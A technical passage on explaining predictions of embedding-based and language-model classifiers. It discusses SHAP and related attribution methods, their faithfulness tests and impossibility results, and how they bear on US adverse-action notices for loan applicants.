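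The choice of classifier makes some difference. Logistic regression with the usual squared penalty makes the same predictions whether it is trained on the original embeddings or on rotated ones. Boosted trees split on one coordinate at a time, so training them on rotated embeddings would generally produce a different model. The score for coordinate 417 reflects how these particular trees use that coordinate, but they split on it only because the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings, happened to use those axes.

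### Whether some axes are special

The rotation argument assumes that the encoder's axes are no better than any others. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why theory suggests this. Each layer of a language model reads from and writes to a shared list of numbers through matrices. Rotating the list and adjusting every matrix to match would give a model with the same outputs but different coordinates.

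Yet some axes are special in trained models. In large models, a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. When they rotated a trained model at random, its error hardly changed. Models they trained with built-in rotations performed as well as the original and had no outliers in the shared list. The special axes therefore seem to be a side effect of training. They mainly suspect Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately.

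Later work supports this explanation. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a small model trained without Adam showed no special axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) largely removed the outliers with a version of Adam that works in rotated axes.

So the premise is false for some coordinates, but this doesn't make them readable. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a handful of outlier coordinates significantly disrupts several older encoders. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) traced these coordinates to how often tokens occur. An important coordinate may therefore reflect token frequency more than anything in a loan application.

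Some newer encoders are trained to make the first part of an embedding, such as the first 256 coordinates, useful by itself. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding (the family used in the health-record study) both adopted this method. It distinguishes that block from the remaining coordinates, but it doesn't give any single coordinate a meaning, because rotating the axes within the block would leave it just as useful.

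Embeddings are also redundant. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) reports that removing up to half of the coordinates at random from six encoders' embeddings reduced performance on search and classification tasks by less than 10%. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), classification barely suffered for two encoders with only 8 coordinates, although another encoder, E5-large, lost about 13 points when cut to 128. If many coordinates contain the same information, two equally accurate classifiers could rely on different ones, so the top-ranked coordinate for one classifier might be missing from the other's ranking.

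### Curves along one coordinate

To draw a dependence plot for coordinate 417, the lender would vary it and hold the other 767 fixed. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, so the squares of its coordinates add up to 1. With the other 767 fixed, coordinate 417 can then only take its actual value or the negative of that value, so at most two points on the curve can correspond to a text. In two dimensions, for example, moving (0.6, 0.8) to (0.9, 0.8) gives a length of 1.20, which no text can produce.

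Without the scaling, the embeddings' length is no longer constrained, but texts still produce separate points, and changing one word usually moves many coordinates at once. Changing one coordinate alone can therefore give a point that no text produces. The trees still return an output for that point, so the plot looks normal. SHAP has the same problem because the interventional rule combines some coordinates from the applicant with others from past borrowers. Integrated gradients with a reference of zeros also have it because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, training doesn't constrain the gradients outside the region of real data.

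Plotting the classifier's output against income avoids these problems. The lender changes the income in the text, embeds each new row and records the output. Every point then comes from text that the encoder has processed, although the row may still be unlikely.

### Carrying the scores back to the fields

Attribution can use the same approach. The lender treats the encoder and the trees as one model, deletes the income line, embeds the shorter row and runs the trees on the result. Every method that needs only outputs works on this combined model. Each prompt requires one encoder call, and the scores again depend on the removal rule.

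A cheaper way is to calculate scores for the coordinates first and then pass them back through the encoder. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, developed such a method for chains of models, including chains whose parts belong to different institutions, as can happen in finance. In outline, each input gets a share of a coordinate's score in proportion to its share of the change in that coordinate. A small example has two fields and two coordinates:

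| | Change due to income | Change due to debt ratio | Total change | Score from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.08 |
| Coordinate 2 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.20 |

Income caused 0.3/0.4 of the first change and 0.1/(−0.5) of the second, so its score is 0.08 × 0.75 + (−0.20) × (−0.2) = +0.10. The debt ratio's score is 0.02 − 0.24 = −0.22. The two scores add up to −0.12, the same total as the coordinate scores.

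The method can be unreliable when a coordinate's total change is small, because it divides the coordinate's score by that change. If income and the debt ratio move a coordinate in opposite directions, its total change can be tiny, but a tree's output may still jump because the coordinate crossed a threshold. Dividing the large score by the tiny change then gives both fields very large scores of opposite sign. The method also needs access to the encoder's weights, and it only approximates the Shapley values of the whole chain.

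Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, predicted suicide among US veterans by embedding clinical notes as 768 numbers and training boosted trees on them. The best AUC was 0.644 from the notes alone and 0.748 with 61 ordinary columns added, such as age, diagnoses and prescriptions. They mapped scores back to words more loosely, by taking the coordinates with the largest SHAP scores and measuring how far each word's own embedding lay from the note's average on those coordinates.

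A word whose embedding is far from the average stands out in the note, but this doesn't show that deleting the word would change the prediction. The embedding also contains information from the surrounding words, so in "denies suicidal thoughts", a high score for "suicidal" could partly come from "denies".

Correlation links coordinates to input fields even more loosely. *NeuroCypher ASD*, a study of autism screening, used correlations in the training data to match its top coordinates to questionnaire items and family history, and it describes the matches as approximate. They may also be unstable, because one coordinate can correlate with several fields that correlate with each other.

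### One score for each source

Suppose a lender adds an embedding of a loan officer's note to the ordinary columns. If the lender only wants to know how much the note contributed, they can treat all of the embedding's coordinates as one feature, either keeping the whole embedding or replacing it with the embedding of a reference note. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) keeps or masks whole groups of inputs in the same way. Rotating the embedding can't affect the result, because this method never separates the coordinates.

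Grouping also changes the scores of the ordinary columns. Suppose the output rises by 0.12 only when both the income and the note are present. If the note counts as one feature, income and the note each get a Shapley value of 0.06. If the note counts as 768 features and the effect requires all of them, each of the 769 features gets 0.12/769, or about 0.00016, and income seems irrelevant. *Shapley Sets* (2023) shows a similar effect under the conditional rule, where the relative importance of two inputs depends on whether a third variable counts as a feature, even though the function is effectively the same.

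As a shortcut, researchers often add up the coordinates' absolute scores, which makes the total depend on the axes again. In the example with the 22.5-degree turn, the absolute scores add up to 1 before the turn and 1.41 after it, while the signed scores add up to 1 both times.

*ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* replaces each discharge note's embedding with the number of its cluster. This cluster number accounted for 5.00% of the total absolute SHAP score, and the ordinary clinical columns accounted for the rest. The share may be small partly because clustering discards most of the information in the embedding.

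A block's share of the SHAP scores does not measure how much worse the predictions would be without it. *Data-Efficient and Explainable Multimodal Survival Prediction in NSCLC* reports both for lung cancer. Clinical columns had the largest SHAP share. The C-index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by survival, was 0.631 with clinical columns alone, 0.553 with images alone and 0.655 with both, so adding the images improved the ranking slightly.

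A model can also rely on text that doesn't measurably improve its predictions. In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026) predicted six decisions in child psychiatry from age, sex, referring department and the word counts of referral notes, rather than embeddings. The text contributed to the fitted models' predictions, but when they tested on 209 later patients, they could not establish that adding it improved those predictions. A likely reason is that the text overlaps with the other inputs. If a note mostly repeats what the department already implies, a model can rely heavily on the note and still predict just as well without it.

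Grouping has an obvious cost for the applicant, who learns that the note lowered the output but not which part of it did.

### Directions with names

Another fix is to replace the embedding coordinates with quantities that people can read. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), a language model writes named features for each text, and a classifier uses them alongside the embeddings and table columns. For projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the top feature was the specificity of the main noun in the title, with a mean absolute SHAP score of 2.25. The funding goal in dollars ranked sixth, at 0.09. These names are much easier to discuss than "emb_730", but SHAP only describes how the classifier uses the column, so a separate check is needed to confirm that the column measures specificity.

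Researchers can also name directions inside the embedding. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a property, such as high income, from a model's activations, and its weights define a direction. A concept vector is a direction that separates examples with a property from examples without it. If the embedding and the direction rotate together, the embedding's measurement along that direction stays the same, so the rotation argument no longer applies.

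When scores are assigned to directions instead of axes, a direction's score depends on which other directions are in the list. Suppose the income direction is (1, 0), the job-security direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the model is again f(z) = z₁. The point (1.6, 0.8) is the sum of the two directions, so with a zero reference, income gets 1 and job security gets 0.6. If the second direction is (0, 1) instead, income gets 1.6 at the same point, even though its own direction hasn't changed.

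The list is also rarely complete. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses embeddings with 4,096 coordinates. One direction for each of 21 fields would leave at least 4,075 dimensions unnamed, so the explanation needs an extra "everything else" feature to cover them. Concept scores still require a reference. *Best of both worlds* (2021), which scores concepts in images, compares several, including black, white, noisy and average images.

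A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds directions without labelled examples. It learns to express each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, plus an error. Researchers usually name these features by reading the texts on which each is most active, so the name describes when a feature is active, not how it affects the output.

### A test of SHAP on sparse autoencoder features

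*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether SHAP scores for such features match the features' effects. The tests used film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for GPT-2's seventh layer.

They first trained a logistic regression probe to predict the label from all the features at the last token, and it had an accuracy of 0.761. They then kept the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in this probe and were active in at least 5% of validation sentences. A second probe, a small neural network using only these features, had an accuracy of 0.735. For each feature, they averaged the signed SHAP scores over 2,000 new sentences, with 100 training sentences as the background.

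To measure the actual effects, they steered GPT-2. They raised one feature at the last token by an amount scaled to its usual activation, turned the features back into activations and let the model continue from there. They measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word, compared with a run that passed through the autoencoder without any edit. This kept the autoencoder's own error from counting as an effect.

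Rank correlations over the 116 features measure how well the scores matched the effects. The importance correlation ignores signs, while the direction correlation includes them.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Probe weight | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 (not significant) |
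| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 (not significant) |
| Small network | Gradient × distance | 0.197 (not significant) | −0.031 (not significant) |

SHAP gave a weak indication of which features mattered, but no indication of the direction of their effects. The plain weights of the logistic regression gave some indication of direction, but none of which features mattered. For the small network, the three attribution methods agreed with each other much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

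Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested two kinds of edit, using 100 pairs of sentences for each. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features whose activation had changed from random ones with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.520, barely better than guessing.

The evidence is limited to one old model, one layer and one task. Four of the eight tests for the logistic regression were significant after correction for multiple testing, but three of the four are the same result, because SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × distance are identical for a linear probe. In ten random draws of 20 features each, no test was significant after correction. But the averages over the draws (0.264 for SHAP's importance and 0.320 for the direction of the weights) were close to the full results,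 so the small samples probably explain the lack of significance.

### Why the size can be right and the direction wrong

For the logistic regression, the averaged SHAP score of feature j has a simple formula:

score_j = w_j × (m_j − b_j),

where w_j is the probe's weight, m_j the feature's average activation in the 2,000 sentences and b_j its average in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of similar sentences, so the difference between the averages is mostly chance. A feature with weight +0.5 and averages of 0.20 and 0.24 gets −0.02, although raising it always raises the probe's output. With another background sample, b_j might be 0.16 and the score +0.02.

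The size of the score is more informative than its sign. Large weights and activations that vary a lot from sentence to sentence both make the score larger. The steering steps were also larger for features with high activations, which could account for part of the 0.256. Dividing each score by m_j − b_j, as Ragodos and colleagues suggest for ordinary columns, would recover the weight, whose correlation for direction was 0.410.

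Scores for single sentences have less of this problem. About 87% of feature activations are zero, so an active feature is usually above its average and its score has the same sign as its weight. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features one at a time on 100 sentences. For the logistic regression, the correlation for direction was 0.144 with the sentence's own scores and −0.311 with the averaged ones. Even 0.144 is low, partly because SHAP explains the probe, while the steering and switching-off tests measure GPT-2. A probe can use a feature to recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 does not use it to choose the next word.

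Correlation between features can also make a feature's effect appear to have the opposite sign. Suppose one feature represents a steady salary, another represents a permanent contract, and the output is 2 × contract − salary. If both features always have the same value x in real text, the output there is also x, so a probe that reads only the salary feature learns a weight of +1. But raising the salary feature by 1 while holding the contract feature fixed lowers the output by 1.

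In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) consider interventions that move the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the observed prompts. They prove that, without further assumptions about the model, no score calculated from activations and outputs on those prompts can determine the size or sign of such an intervention's effect. They tested four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For features chosen for their large probe weights, the weight was typically more than 100 times the measured effect of a small steering step.

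In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature ranked first by an association-based score hardly changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

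A feature's effect may also depend on the text around it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary with the input and the wording of the prompt, and sometimes go against the intended direction, so no single sign can describe such a feature. It is also possible to get the sign wrong by mistake, because a direction and its exact opposite have the same absolute correlation with a concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that its first steering code pushed one feature the wrong way and measured an effect of exactly zero.

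When the weights are available, gradients of the model's output predict the direction of an effect better than the probe does. In Guo and colleagues' tests, gradients correctly predicted the sign of the effect of switching off a single feature in 91% to 97% of cases with a non-zero effect, against 17% to 35% for the probe. The comparison puts the probe at some disadvantage because it read only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for features active only earlier, and each such prediction counted as wrong. Gradients are accurate only for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their highest observed activation, the error was more than half the size of the predicted effect in most cases.

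## Faithfulness: what it means, how it is tested and what is provably out of reach

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. Many papers call this property fidelity, and Ragodos and colleagues divide it into soundness and completeness. A sound explanation contains only correct statements about the model, and a complete one covers all of the model's behaviour. An explanation that gives one score for each of three fields can't be complete, because countless models would produce the same scores. It can still be sound, depending on what a reader takes the scores to mean.

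The applicant's fixed-value score of −0.08 for income only compares the model's outputs at incomes of 42,000 and 65,000, and two model calls confirm it. A loan officer may also conclude from the score that income hurt the applicant more than time in the job did, or that a slightly higher income would have helped. Those conclusions can be wrong even if the score is calculated correctly.

### Faithful to what

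Suppose a model uses income and ignores the debt ratio, but an explanation names the debt ratio as the main reason for a refusal. The explanation is false, but a loan officer would probably find it plausible, since debt is a familiar reason for refusing loans. It may also be stable, meaning that it comes out the same every time the lender runs the software. It may even agree with a boosted-tree model that the lender trusts, if that model was trained on the same table and relies on the debt ratio.

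Asking people whether an explanation makes sense tests only its plausibility. Comparing it with an explanation of a tree model doesn't test its faithfulness either, because the two models may rely on different columns. If income and the debt ratio are closely correlated in a lender's table, one model can predict well from income and another equally well from the debt ratio. Correct explanations of these models would disagree completely, while software that printed the tree model's ranking for every model would agree with it perfectly. The rank correlation of 0.65 between TabSHAP's scores for a language model and SHAP scores for XGBoost is therefore no evidence for or against TabSHAP.

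A second ambiguity is whether scores should be faithful to the model's input-output function or to its internal computation. Two models with the same input-output function get identical Shapley values, even if one calculates debt payments and the other relies on stored combinations. Such scores can be faithful to the function, but they contain no information about the internal computation. Most tests of faithfulness also compare scores with outputs, so passing them shows only that a method describes the function.

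### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common test removes fields in the order of their scores and records the output after each step. Ragodos and colleagues give the idea behind it, which is that removing fields with high scores should have a large effect on the output. In the applicant's case, the Shapley values rank the debt ratio as the field that lowered the output most, followed by time in the job, while income raised it. Removing the fields in that order should make the output rise quickly. The outputs for the eight shortened prompts give these deletion curves:

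| Order of removal | All fields | One removed | Two removed | None left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| debt ratio, time in job, income | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| time in job, debt ratio, income | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| income, time in job, debt ratio | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The Shapley order does best because it has the highest average. An insertion curve starts from the empty prompt and adds the fields in the same order. On this curve the output should fall quickly, and it goes from 0.70 to 0.58, 0.48 and 0.52.

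Both curves depend only on the order of the scores. If the lender multiplied every score by ten, the curves would stay the same, so a good curve is no evidence that the debt ratio's score of −0.167 is the right size.

The test is also circular if it removes fields in the same way as the method it grades. Suppose the lender compares two rankings. The first comes from deleting each line by itself, which changes the output by +0.22 for the debt ratio, +0.10 for time in the job and −0.04 for income, so the debt ratio ranks first. The second comes from replacing each value with the table's average. The average income of 65,000 raises the output to 0.60, and suppose the average time in the job raises it to 0.57. If the average debt ratio is 40%, the output stays at 0.52, because the curve is flat between 30% and 45%. Income therefore ranks first in the second ranking.

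| Source of the ranking | First field | Change when deleted | Change when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletions | debt ratio | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Single replacements | income | −0.04 | +0.08 |

Each ranking scores best on the test that uses its own removal rule and fails the other. No ranking can score higher than single deletion on the first step of a deletion test, because that step repeats the calculation that produced the single-deletion ranking. TabSHAP's published curves have this problem too.

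A better test would use the change the reader cares about. If real applicants sometimes leave their income off the form, deleting the line tests something that happens in practice. If the explanation is supposed to tell applicants how they compare with others, replacing the income is the right test. If the purpose is unclear, the lender can run both tests and report both results. A ranking that does well only under the rule used to produce it gives no information about the other kind of change.

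With a small model, researchers can instead drop a column from the table, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses, so the model never has to process an incomplete row. They can't do this with a frozen language model, and even where retraining is possible, the result describes a new model. If income and the debt ratio contain the same information, a model retrained without income can use the debt ratio instead, so accuracy hardly drops even if the original model relied entirely on income.

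### Tests with a known answer

A randomisation check replaces some or all of the model's weights with random numbers and recalculates the scores. The model loses what it learned, so the scores should change. If they barely change, the method must be picking up something else, such as the length or position of each line.

Failing the check is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little, especially if the method only changes prompts and compares outputs. Such a method will almost always pass, because a model with random weights gives completely different outputs. The check is more useful for methods that use gradients or activations, where part of the score can come from the structure of the network or the input. It also requires access to the weights, so a lender using a closed model could instead shuffle the labels of the example borrowers in the prompt. The scores should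 change if the model was learning from those labels, but they might not if it relies on its general knowledge of lending.

Researchers can also test a method against a known answer by training a model to follow weights they have chosen. They then have to calculate the correct attribution scores from those weights, because the two can differ even in sign. A positive weight can correctly produce a negative score, as in the linear income example, and comparing the two directly would count this as an error. A method that recovers a simple rule chosen by the researchers may still fail on a model whose fields interact.

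Evidence for language models is limited. TokenSHAP barely beat random scores at picking out inserted words, and SHAP scores for GPT-2's internal features did not predict the direction of the measured effects. Neither test used table rows, so these results don't show how accurate field-level scores would be for a loan prompt.

### What a correct score cannot show

Even exact scores may not tell the applicant whether to raise or lower a value. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a preprint later published in PNAS, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only the scores can tell how the model behaves close to one case. Two tasks depend on this. Recourse is choosing the direction in which to change a value, and spurious feature detection is finding out whether small changes to a field affect the output at all.

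Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete, which here means that the scores add up to the output for the case minus the average output over the reference rows.
- It is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per field, each field gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires some of the reference rows to lie outside the neighbourhood of the applicant, and the class of possible models to include functions that follow any chosen curve near the applicant and consist of two straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks can represent such functions.

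The problem appears even with a single field, where completeness allows only one score, f(x) minus the average of f. Suppose three models rate applicants by income alone, and the reference is three past borrowers with incomes of 30,000, 50,000 and 115,000. Models A and B return 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 for those borrowers, and model C returns 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50.

| Model | Output at 40,000 | At 42,000 | At 44,000 | Average over past borrowers | Score at 42,000 |
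|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | +0.10 |

A and B have the same score, but a small raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. A's predictions match C's exactly for the applicant and everyone with a similar income, yet their scores have opposite signs.

The general proof builds such pairs for any number of fields:

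1. Choose a window around the applicant's income and two curves inside it, for example one that rises and one that falls.
2. Let both models depend on income only. By linearity, income's score is then the same as in a one-field model, and every other field gets zero.
3. By completeness, income's score is the output at 42,000 minus the average output over the reference rows.
4. Bend each curve outside the window until its average gives the score you want. This works because some reference incomes lie outside the window.
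5. The two models now have identical scores for every field and opposite behaviour near the applicant.

Any rule for interpreting the scores must give the same answer for both models. If the rule says "rising" with probability 0.6 when it receives these scores, it is right about the rising model 60% of the time and about the falling one 40% of the time. The two always add up to 100%, as they would for someone who guessed without looking at the model. Bilodeau and colleagues state this as an inequality between specificity and sensitivity, the worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model:

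specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that scores are useless for the models people train, which may be much simpler than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. They took models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, drew a from a standard normal, and compared the signs of the score and the slope at x = 1. Under a mild condition on the reference, the signs differ between 25% and 50% of the time. For n = 2 and a reference in which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6, the slope is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.4a − 1. These have opposite signs when a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30% of draws.

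They then ran the two tasks on real data: five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test cases per network. To find the true answer, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 evenly spaced values. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tables, plain gradients, gradients averaged over slightly disturbed copies of the case, and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

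The tabular models were small networks trained on numeric columns, so the result may not carry over to a language model that reads a serialised row. The theorem is more clearly relevant to language models. It assumes continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof works for discrete inputs with more than a few values, and incomes written as text have that many.

For a yes-or-no field in a model without interactions, however, the sign of the score is always right, because the score is the difference between the outputs for "yes" and "no" multiplied by the share of reference rows with the other answer. A lender who knows that the output never falls as income rises can also rule out models like B, which the theorem assumes are possible.

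People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unsafe. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in *Nature* that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on how the treatment changed patients' survival. But a rule can also have a value of zero because its effects in combination with different sets of other rules cancel out.

### Asking the model directly

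Running the model at the three values in question, 40,000, 42,000 and 44,000, distinguishes A from B with certainty, as long as repeated calls give the same output. The applicant's own income curve already shows that a higher income leads to a more favourable output, although income's interventional score is −0.04.

Bilodeau and colleagues make this reply themselves and calculate how many calls it takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of a field, and the user wants to know whether it changes by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ. The user tries n random values in that range and reports an effect if any of them gives one. This never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with a probability of at least

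1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five calls give 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. The number of calls grows exponentially if several fields may change together. For ten fields with the same settings, the estimate is about 20,000 calls.

The guarantee depends on the limit L, and no such limit is known for a language model that reads numbers as text. A lender can still test every value that matters to the applicant.

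Computing the curves takes a reasonable number of model calls if only one field varies at a time. Trying 20 values for each of 21 fields takes 420 calls, about as many as the 440 that AlMarri and colleagues estimated for one loan's Shapley values. For an applicant who wants to know what to change, the curves are a better use of those calls.

### When the wrong field comes first

Shapley values can also rank fields in a misleading order. Huang and Marques-Silva showed this in 2024 for SHAP on models with true-or-false inputs, according to *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026).

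A lending example with two fields shows how this can happen. The model returns 0.50 for every new customer. For existing customers, it returns 0.80 after a long time in the job and 0.40 after a short time. All four combinations of the two fields are equally common in the table. The applicant is a new customer with a short time in the job.

| Fields known | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.55 |
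| new customer | 0.50 |
| short time in job | 0.45 |
| both | 0.50 |

Customer status changes the output by −0.05 if it is added first and by +0.05 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet customer status alone guarantees the output of 0.50, and changing it alone would move the output to 0.40. Time in the job changes the output by −0.10 or by 0, so its Shapley value is −0.05, even though it has no influence on the output for a new customer.

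One reply is that the scores are correct answers to a different question, which is how to divide the gap between 0.50 and the table's average of 0.55. A short time in the job does lower the expected output for someone whose customer status is unknown. But few readers of a score would have this question in mind.

The lender can also change the output being explained to 1 if the model returns the applicant's 0.50 and 0 otherwise. The four averages become 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, so customer status gets 0.5 and time in the job gets 0. This matches the logic of the case, but the attributions no longer show the direction of the effect. With a language model, almost every change to the prompt moves the output slightly, so the lender would have to decide how close to 0.50 counts as the same.

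A stricter approach replaces scores with the smallest set of fields that guarantees the output whatever the other fields contain. Here that set is customer status alone. The method suits small decision trees, where software can check every combination of values. A language model with 21 fields has too many combinations to check, and any field that changes the decision in some unusual combination would count as relevant.

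### Rankings that change with the training run

In a May 2026 preprint, Caraker and two other independent researchers give another impossibility result. They show that when a model is trained on correlated features, no ranking of those features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, and stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed. Complete here means that it ranks every feature without ties, not that the scores add up.

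The proof starts with two equally good models from separate training runs, one relying more on income and the other more on the debt ratio. A stable method must give both models the same ranking, and a complete ranking must put one of the two fields first. Whichever field comes first, the ranking is wrong for one of the models.

This depends on whether such pairs of models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they are unavoidable when correlated features have equal standing. In boosted trees, whichever feature the first tree happens to split on absorbs most of the shared information. Under their assumptions, its attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times its partner's, where ρ is the correlation, or 2.8 times at a correlation of 0.8. Random forests, whose trees don't build on one another, divide the credit more evenly as trees are added.

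In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They call this a lower bound, because the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at its chosen threshold. But a low detection rate doesn't rule out false alarms among the flagged datasets. They had a computer check 305 theorems and lemmas, which protects against errors in the proofs but can't confirm that their assumptions about boosted trees hold for real ones. They also mistakenly say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible, although SHAP has both properties.

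Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the importance scores and report a tie when the averages are too close. They say that this reduces the share of rankings that flip to below 1%. The number of models needed for a given pair of features is

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the true gap between the two scores and σ is how much the gap varies from one model to the next. If σ is three times Δ, the formula gives 25 models.

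An explanation averaged over 25 models describes the group, and may be wrong about the one model that produced the applicant's output. Ragodos and colleagues also tried averaging over several accurate models and reported promising results, but their purpose was to learn about relationships in the data. For one applicant's decision, a ranking that changes after retraining can still be perfectly faithful, because the model has changed too.

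The two goals are compatible if the lender also makes its decisions with the average of the 25 models. The averaged Shapley values then describe the model in use, by the linearity axiom. This holds for one applicant's signed scores. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging absolute scores over many rows, which describes overall importance and not a single decision.

### What replaces retraining for a frozen model

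A lender that fine-tunes a language model can repeat the training with other seeds, at considerable cost. With a frozen model there is no training run to repeat. If the lender also keeps the prompt fixed and stores the outputs, the proof does not apply, and the ranking is stable until the provider updates the model.

But the lender's arbitrary choices of field order, wording and example borrowers resemble a random seed. If two equally accurate prompts lead to opposite rankings, the same contradiction follows. Here, stability means that the ranking stays the same when the prompt changes.

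The test that Caraker and colleagues propose for retrained models works here too. Suppose the lender tries five equally accurate prompts and calculates how much more the debt ratio lowered the output than income did: −0.02, +0.04, −0.03, +0.05 and +0.01. The average is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.035. Dividing the average by its standard error gives

0.01 / (0.035 / √5) ≈ 0.6.

This is well below the threshold of 1.96, so the lender should report a tie. If the true gap between the two fields is 0.01, or one percentage point, then by the formula the lender would need 34 prompts to determine which ranks higher. At 440 calls per prompt, that is about 15,000 calls for one applicant.

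Averaging over prompts has the same limit as averaging over models. If the lender scores applicants with only one of the prompts, the explanation should describe that prompt, and the spread across the others shows how arbitrary its ranking is. If the lender decides by averaging the outputs of several prompts, the averaged attribution scores are the right explanation.

### The reasons a lender must give

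In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the reasons or how to get them. This duty comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes the text and official commentary in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so the law requires a form of faithfulness.

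Under the rule, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

For credit scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and pick the factors with the largest shortfall. One uses the average of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as in this invented scorecard:

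| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Debt ratio | 15 | 22 | 28 |
| Time in job | 10 | 20 | 16 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 10 points for time in the job when compared with those who just passed, but 13 points for the debt ratio when compared with all applicants. The lender may name either as the main reason, although the model and the applicant are the same.

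In a scorecard that adds up points, a field's interventional Shapley value is the applicant's points for that field minus the reference group's average, which is the shortfall with its sign reversed. So Shapley values fit this legal duty quite well. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that the applicant can't learn from them which way to change a field, but the notice only has to identify factors and doesn't have to give advice.

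A language model does not assign separate points to each field, and its fields interact. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it does not mention Shapley values. A lender could stay close to the accepted methods by taking its reference rows from applicants who just passed. Deleting lines from the prompt uses no reference group. It gave the applicant's income a score of +0.04, while comparing that income with 65,000 gave −0.08. A notice based on deletion would omit income, while one based on the comparison could list it as the main reason.

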